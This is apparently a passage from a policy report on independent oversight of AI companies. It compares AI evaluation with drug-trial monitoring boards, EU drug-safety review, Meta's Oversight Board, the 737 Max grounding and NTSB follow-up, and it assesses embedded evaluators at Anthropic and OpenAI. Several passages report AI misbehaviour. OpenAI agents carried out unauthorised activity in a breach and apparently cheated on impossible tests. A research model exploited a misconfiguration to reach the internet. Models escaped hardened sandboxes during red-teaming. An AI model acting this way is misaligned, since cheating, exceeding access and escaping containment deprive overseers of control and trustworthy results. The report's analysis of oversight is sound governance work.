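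In many large drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) don't know who is getting the drug. A statistician outside the sponsor's team does know, and prepares a comparison of the groups for the monitoring board. The board typically consists of a few doctors and at least one statistician. It discusses the comparison in private and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. A charter written beforehand sets out when the board will meet and how large a difference would justify stopping, with stricter significance levels because the data are checked repeatedly.

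The secrecy keeps the sponsor's hopes from influencing the trial. A company that saw early results might want to stop the trial if they were good, or redefine success if they were bad.

In 2006 Pfizer was testing a cholesterol drug, torcetrapib, in about 15,000 patients. On 2 December the trial's safety monitoring board told the company that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day. Two days earlier, its executives had been promoting the drug to investors without having seen the deaths broken down by group.

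The sponsor still makes the decision. In late 2003, the board of a US government trial of oestrogen could not agree on whether to stop the trial, and the sponsor, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), stopped it. A board can also embarrass a sponsor. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective in an American trial. The monitoring board, which the NIH had appointed, told the company and US officials that the figure might rest on outdated data. The government published the board's concern within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76 percent two days later. The change was small, but the public learned of the dispute because the board could report to US officials as well as to the company.

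An AI developer could use this design by giving an update to a random half of its users and sending the harm figures for each half to an outside board. In the hypothetical chatbot case, the product team would see that people liked the warmer version, while the board would see whether it led to more reports of self-harm. If the team and the board had agreed on a limit for harm beforehand, the update's popularity could not outweigh the harm in the way that users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

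Keeping the figures from the developer would be harder than in medicine, because the developer stores the conversations on its own servers. It would have to restrict its staff's access and let an outsider check who had looked at them. Another difference is that patients in a trial have agreed to take part, whereas most chatbot users would not know they were in an experiment.

### The European drug safety committee

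The European Medicines Agency's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, is a closer model for reviewing released AI because it mainly deals with medicines already on sale. Each EU country appoints a member, and the Commission appoints six scientific experts, plus representatives of patients and health professionals.

Staff at the agency and at national regulators search a shared database of suspected side effects. If they find a possible link that deserves attention, a designated assessor has 30 days to confirm it. The committee, which meets monthly, then decides how urgent the signal is and asks the manufacturer for data. It can recommend a new warning, another study or limits on who should take the medicine. In a serious case, a formal review can end with the medicine's suspension.

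The committee can also work quickly. On 11 March 2021 Denmark paused AstraZeneca's vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots, and several other countries followed. The committee held an extra meeting and announced on 18 March that the benefits still outweighed the risks, though a link to rare clots was possible. By 7 April it had examined 86 reports of clots in the brain or abdomen, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people. It recommended listing the clots as a very rare side effect. Each government then decided how much of the risk estimated by the committee to accept, and they set different age limits for the vaccine.

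For most new medicines, a recommendation to suspend goes to a second committee and then to the Commission, which makes the binding decision. These later steps can weaken the recommendation. In January 2018 the safety committee recommended suspending hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid for patients who have lost blood, because it raised the risk of kidney injury and death in some critically ill people. The Commission asked for further review, and regulators kept the product on sale with tighter restrictions. A later study found that doctors were still giving it to patients who should not have had it, and the Commission suspended it in 2022.

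Unlike AI assessors, the committee receives safety data that drug companies must supply by law, and it has a database that lets regulators find a signal before a company mentions it.

### The EU scientific panel on AI

Article 68 of the EU AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office supervise general-purpose models. The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI providers. In 2025 it invited applications for 60 places with renewable two-year terms.

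Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must identify the provider's contact point and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or make a request under Article 93.

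An alert could serve as an early trigger because it doesn't require confirmed harm or a request from the provider or a government. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert or explain a decision not to, and Article 90 sets no deadline. The panel also can't demand data from the provider. It has to persuade the Commission to request the data, which makes it hard to collect the evidence that would justify an alert.

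No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that the panel has issued none, because Article 90 does not require publication. The AI Office's investigation of the Hugging Face breach followed a notification from OpenAI. The Commission could make the alert system more credible by publishing, each year, the number of alerts and its response to each, with confidential details removed.

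### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. If the Board decides that a post should come down or go back up, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days.

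*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both Board members, and "in part" can describe very different degrees of adoption. The Board has been deciding cases since late 2020, so 200 decisions is roughly three a month, from two of the largest platforms in the world. At that rate it can set precedents but could not handle a stream of incidents.

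The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned an interim measure, Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts on 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook referred the case to the Board two weeks later. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook had set no end date, and gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

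The Oversight Board asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven, including some about whether the design of its news feed had made Trump's posts more visible. Later that year, the Board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. Facebook had agreed to accept the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it kept control of the evidence about its product. This arrangement would be worse for AI, where the model's design is usually what is under suspicion.

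Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, draws on this experience in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) to consider what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company does something similar when it gives up a decision before it knows what outcome it will want. According to Yoshino and Lemos, Nossel has also criticised Anthropic's constitution for Claude for lacking an enforcement mechanism and not recognising users' rights.

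Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, members from around the world and published reasons for each decision. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose governing agreement is not public and whose trustees serve one-year terms. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, reports that the Oversight Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, so the Board has an interest in this argument. The recommendations are still sensible, but they omit the power to make the company answer, which is the power the Board most clearly lacked in the Trump case.

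### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with ongoing access inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't establish whether a company's monitoring covers all its models or how staff respond to an alarm. Inside access can help assessors check both. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

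In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. In November OpenAI announced arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study how AI models behave or how they work internally. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are clearest, using EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

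| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, at a level similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
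| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information; nothing about internal-only models may appear |
| What the assessor can say about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether that mattered | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions mattered |

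OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Neither company claims a veto over unfavourable findings. OpenAI's terms for Transluce are much narrower than Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The rules on conversations with staff matter most for investigating an incident. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, which found the wiki posts by OpenAI's agents, told NPR that no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such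 work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but an engineer who reported an ignored warning to Apollo would take a risk with no assurance that the warning would become public.

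The other two arrangements differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which may be useful to OpenAI but is not much of a check on the company.

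### What redaction did to METR's first findings

On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

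In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible.

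This is the best evidence so far that embedded assessors can help with escalation. An outsider read the private version and told the public that the company's position was less certain than it had sounded. The episode resembles the AstraZeneca dispute, except that METR's correction came more than two months after the report, and readers had to take much of it on trust.

### The auditors promised to the White House

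In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors may start work before there is agreement on what they should check.

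According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping the voluntary commitments. But an auditor usually checks whether a company follows a standard, while an assessor may look for problems that no standard covers, which is more useful when a new kind of harm appears.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. Insurers would have a reason to be strict about harm that leads to large claims, but much less reason to care about harm that seldom reaches a court, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

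### How independent the assessors are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

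Funding can also compromise an assessor's independence, though less directly. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing, equipment and office space. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold Anthropic shares. Drug companies usually pay the members of their monitoring boards, so a fee need not compromise a body's independence if its members have other jobs and can afford to lose the fee. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz recounts a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might one day want such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer it assesses.

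The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published an open letter in September on how companies should embed evaluators. The letter calls for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent", and more than 200 people signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that many of the Forum's member organisations share board members, advisers and donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk.

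Evaluators funded by donors who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to share a blind spot than to go easy on a developer, because those donors are unlikely to want leniency. Organisations with similar staff and donors may all look hard for models that deceive their developers, while none looks for a chatbot that harms lonely people. The scope of the first assessments at OpenAI fits this concern.

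Developers have good reasons to want confidentiality. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, once trying to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Such incidents justify strict security for assessors more than they justify letting a developer decide which findings are secret, so someone other than the developer should settle disputes about redaction.

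At OpenAI, Transluce can take such disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will give the committee its complete findings. This access is valuable because the committee can stop a release, as Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* reported when the company restructured the committee in 2024. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and an essay in Just Security notes that its decisions are not public, so outsiders might never know if Transluce reported something alarming and the committee did nothing.

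Experts are also scarce. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the people who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives incident reports, while a fourth works at Transluce. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Longer cooling-off periods would make assessors more independent but leave fewer people eligible. Training more assessors and recruiting from medicine and consumer protection would help more than lengthening those periods.

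Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, government staff who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is generous, because an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* also describes supervisors as having wide discretion and powers to gather information. However, METR has more freedom to publish than American bank examiners, whose reports are generally confidential.

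### What assessors would need to review harm

Suppose a company released the hypothetical chatbot's update today, with assessors already on site. At OpenAI, the first assessments cover models in training and internal use, so a rise in self-harm reports from the public would probably fall outside them. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a rule for referring such a case to METR. At either company, the assessors might have no right to see the reports, despite working on site.

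The other standing bodies suggest most of what is missing.

| Requirement | Where it exists | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| A case opens without an invitation | Monitoring boards meet on dates set in advance | A week with 60 reports opens a case automatically |
| Figures on harm for each version | Monitoring boards compare treatment groups | Assessors get reports and sampled conversations from before and after the update |
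| A duty to supply evidence | European drug companies must provide safety data | The company preserves records, and assessors can interview anyone who worked on the update |
| Members who understand the harm | Patients and health professionals sit on the European committee | Psychiatrists and people who have survived a suicidal crisis join the review |
| A deadline for the company's answer | Meta has 60 days to answer a recommendation | The company has 24 hours to answer on interim measures and 60 days on lasting changes |
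| Protection from dismissal | Meta cannot take back the money in the Board's trust | The company cannot end the arrangement while a case is open |

A contract could provide nearly all of this, and a company that wanted to prove its good faith could sign one now. But a company under enough pressure can break a contract and accept the consequences later, so the law should require companies to supply evidence. Assessors also need permission to take unredacted findings directly to a regulator, which can keep trade secrets confidential and has powers that assessors lack.

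The assessors probably shouldn't have the final say over a product, since they are few and can be wrong about what users need. It would work better if any interim restriction they recommended took effect after 24 hours unless a named executive rejected it in writing and sent the reasons to the regulator. The company could still refuse, but that executive would be accountable for the refusal if more people were hurt.

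Governments could reduce the conflict over funding by charging every frontier developer a levy and letting a public body assign the assessors. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

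## Resuming use and following up on findings

A restriction based on early evidence needs a rule for ending it. Without one, a company may lift the restriction when complaints about it become louder than complaints about the harm. Before a restricted system returns, the company should be able to show that:

- it knows what caused the harm;
- tests of the correction were successful;
- its monitoring would detect a recurrence;
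- a named person or body outside the product team has accepted the evidence.

A system can return to use before the cause of the harm is fully explained. US health agencies resumed use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine before they fully understood the blood clots linked to it, because they knew roughly how often the clots occurred and could warn doctors.

### How long a trial return should last

When a company gives a corrected version to only a tenth of its users, few reports in the first week are weak evidence that the fix worked. In the hypothetical chatbot case, those users should file about four reports a week if the retraining worked and about seven if the fault remains. The company wants at most a 5 percent chance of approving a version that still has the fault.

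| Length of trial | Most reports allowed | Chance that a sound version passes | Chance that a faulty version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 | 24% | 3% |
| 2 weeks | 7 | 45% | 3% |
| 4 weeks | 19 | 81% | 5% |

Four weeks is therefore about the minimum. A partial fix is much harder to detect. If the retrained version still raised reports by 30 percent, a trial on a tenth of users would need about five months to detect this as reliably. A trial on half of users would need about a month, but would expose five times as many people to the fault.

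A company can also replay the cases where the old version failed. OpenAI did this with its monitor for long-running internal sessions, using a small set of tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI classed the ones they missed as low-severity. Replays are quick and put nobody at risk, but they cover only known failures, and a small set can't show that a monitor is reliable. Even if a monitor catches all 20 failures in a test, it could still miss up to 14 percent of similar ones (at 95 percent confidence).

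### The return of the Boeing 737 Max

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 Max crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most other regulators.

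In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This activated MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

In April 2019, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Christopher Hart, a former chair of the NTSB, led it. The panel examined how the FAA had originally approved the flight controls, and had no authority over when the aircraft could return to service. Its October 2019 report made 12 recommendations. The report found that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function, and that the FAA had not known enough about the system to judge it properly.

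The FAA handled the return separately. Specialists from NASA, the US Air Force and elsewhere checked the new software, regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate pilot training, and test pilots flew the aircraft for three days in mid-2020. The work also uncovered faults that had played no part in the crashes, including wires to the tail that ran too close together. The FAA required these changes, among others:

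- MCAS compares two sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overpower it.
- Airlines separate the wires to the tail.
- Pilots train for an MCAS failure in a full flight simulator.
- Airlines test the sensors on each stored aircraft and fly it without passengers before using it again.

Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, signed the order ending the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months after it began. The FAA had published a draft of the required changes in August and invited comments. It released a long summary of its review with the order, but withheld many of Boeing's technical documents. FlyersRights, a passenger group, sued for them so that independent experts could check the work, and lost.

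The decision was still much more independent than if Boeing had made it. In late 2019 the company was predicting approval by the end of the year, and Dickson told it this was unrealistic. Other regulators made their own decisions. Europe allowed flights from January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger service only in January 2023.

### What the 737 Max review missed

No later crash appears to have involved MCAS, so the correction seems to have worked. But in April 2021, airlines stopped flying about 100 of the aircraft because a change in Boeing's manufacturing had left some electrical equipment poorly earthed. In the Portland accident in January 2024, a panel blew out because workers had not refitted its bolts.

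The reviews before the 737 Max returned to service had focused on flight controls and pilot training, and examined Boeing's factories in less depth. Fixing MCAS did not address poor record-keeping on the assembly line. From late 2019, FAA inspectors, instead of Boeing's staff, issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new plane, but they did not catch the missing bolts.

Before use resumes, reviewers should therefore check whether the weakness that let one fault through could have let others through too. The US nuclear regulator's inspectors do this when they assess how far a plant's problems extend. Keeping a product off the market until its maker has no other faults would be unreasonable, so the wider inquiry can continue after the product returns, with its own deadline.

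After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also reviewed its models' past activity broadly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If it had investigated only that breach, many of those organisations might never have found out.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice paused and restarted work on its most capable models. Both pauses concerned research rather than released products, but they are the best recent examples of how an AI company decides to resume.

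Immediately after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. When the company announced this on 18 August, much of the work on its upcoming Astra model was still paused because the work had not yet moved to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research had priority for the move. The largest planned training run was also on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence about how the models behaved.

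This gradual approach is sensible because it let useful work restart early without tying the riskiest work to the same deadline. A company could do the same with a chatbot by restoring short conversations before long ones.

The second pause followed the September incident in which a research model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually become a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company resumed training and internal use on 1 October but does not appear to have published such documentation for that restart.

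OpenAI published its explanation on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had moved frontier training offline, added several layers of isolation and used its strongest models to attack them. Those models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

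| Condition | 737 Max, November 2020 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause | MCAS acted on false readings from one sensor | A misconfiguration let a model reach the internet |
| Tested correction | Simulator sessions and test flights before the return | Attacks by OpenAI's own models, described three weeks after the restart |
| Monitoring | Incident reports and satellite tracking of flights | Automated monitoring of training, and continued attacks on the containment |
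| Who accepted the evidence | The head of the FAA, then regulators elsewhere | OpenAI; no outside approval announced |
| Published evidence | A draft for comment, then a long summary | A general argument for safety documentation beforehand; a specific account 22 days afterwards |

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also less complete than the FAA's. A misconfiguration explains how the model could get online, but not why it tried to. If nobody can explain the attempt, removing internet access is a reasonable correction, because it should work whatever the cause. It would not be enough for a released agent that needs the internet to do its job.

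OpenAI itself decided to resume use. The Reuters report carried by KSL doesn't name an executive who approved the decision or an outside body that accepted the evidence. METR and Redwood Research's findings would have been more useful on 30 September, when they could have affected the decision. The vulnerabilities they found don't prove that the restart was a mistake, because one weakness may not be enough to get through several layers of isolation.

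The US guidance on control incidents came out on 16 October, too late for OpenAI to follow before restarting. NIST, NSA and CISA devote one of their ten practices to recovery. They advise companies to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity, which means restoring the arrangement that failed would not be enough. They also recommend practising recovery in drills. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them about the risks.

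This standard is lower than aviation's because the guidance is voluntary and the executive works for the company that benefits from restarting. It would still be an improvement if companies published the executive's name and reasons. If a released system has seriously hurt people, a regulator should have to accept the evidence before the system returns to full use. The company's own safety staff could decide on small corrections that it can reverse within minutes.

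### Turning findings into changes

The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, so it keeps a public record of what happens to them. Each recommendation goes to a named recipient, such as the FAA or a manufacturer. By law, the US transport secretary has 90 days to say whether the department, which includes the FAA, will carry out a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. A refusal must include reasons. The NTSB asks other recipients to reply within the same time, but they don't have to. Its staff then assess each reply and update the status of the recommendation. The main categories are:

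| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient is making suitable progress |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient has refused or is too slow, and the NTSB is still pressing |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the NTSB asked |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient has not done it, and the NTSB has stopped pressing |

The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967. By its own count, recipients have acted acceptably on about four in five of those it has closed. That is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but in this figure a minor correction to a manual counts the same as a major change to aircraft. The figure also leaves out recommendations that are still open, some of which have been open for many years.

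A slow response to a known problem can let it recur, as happened with the two-hour cockpit voice recorder. In July 2017, an Air Canada airliner nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four other airliners were waiting. Its recorder had overwritten the event before investigators could get the recording. In 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders for both new and existing aircraft. The FAA had still not required them when the Portland crew's recording was lost in the same way in January 2024. Congress ordered the change that May, nearly seven years after the San Francisco near miss.

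AI has no comparable public record. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, checking whether they do, and sharing the lessons with the whole industry. A regulator could start with a list that gives each finding an owner, a deadline and a status. Because a model might be in use for only a few months, 90 days would be too long to wait for a reply, and 30 would be better. The regulator should close a finding only after testing the change, since a developer can honestly report installing a new filter that doesn't work.

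Follow-up on findings should extend beyond the company that had the incident, as the Hugging Face breach shows. Outside investigators found that impossible test tasks had probably encouraged the agents to cheat. Any developer using similar tests could check them within days, but none is required to report whether it did. Some lessons already spread through ordinary software security. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software when it announced that training was resuming. Publishing such details too early can help attackers, so developers should first share them privately with those who can fix the flaw, then publish them after an agreed delay.

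### When a new model arrives before the review ends

Suppose a review of the invented chatbot takes four months, and the company replaces the underlying model after three. If the review body closes the case because the old model is gone, the company can avoid any unwelcome finding by releasing a new model. But if the restriction automatically continues, it may keep users from a new model that doesn't have the fault.

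The 737 Max raised a similar problem. Boeing had the aircraft approved as a new version of a design from the 1960s, so the FAA focused on what had changed. The international panel recommended assessing each change for its effects on the whole aircraft. A new AI model may likewise share training data, user ratings, filters or standing instructions with the one before it. If the chatbot flattered people because the company trained it on their approval, a larger model trained on the same ratings could easily have the same fault.

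The restriction should therefore apply to the product, whatever model it runs on, until the company shows that the new model lacks the fault. The review body could run both models on the prompts that exposed the problem, so the company would have to keep a working copy of the old one. If the new model passes, the company could release it to a limited group of users for the four-week trial described above. This would give the company a reason to correct the fault in the new model instead of waiting for the review to lapse.

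A new model that passes the old test may still fail in a different way. OpenAI acknowledges that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes rigorous safety cases harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. This complexity also limits what the company can learn from small training runs before it starts its largest one. Evidence from an earlier or smaller model can help evaluators decide what to test, but the new model still needs its own tests.

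The review body should normally finish examining the old model too, though it could narrow the review to causes that the new model might share. It could stop early if the two models have little in common and nobody still uses the old one. It could rarely be sure that nobody still uses an open-weight model, because copies may stay in use for years after the developer replaces it.
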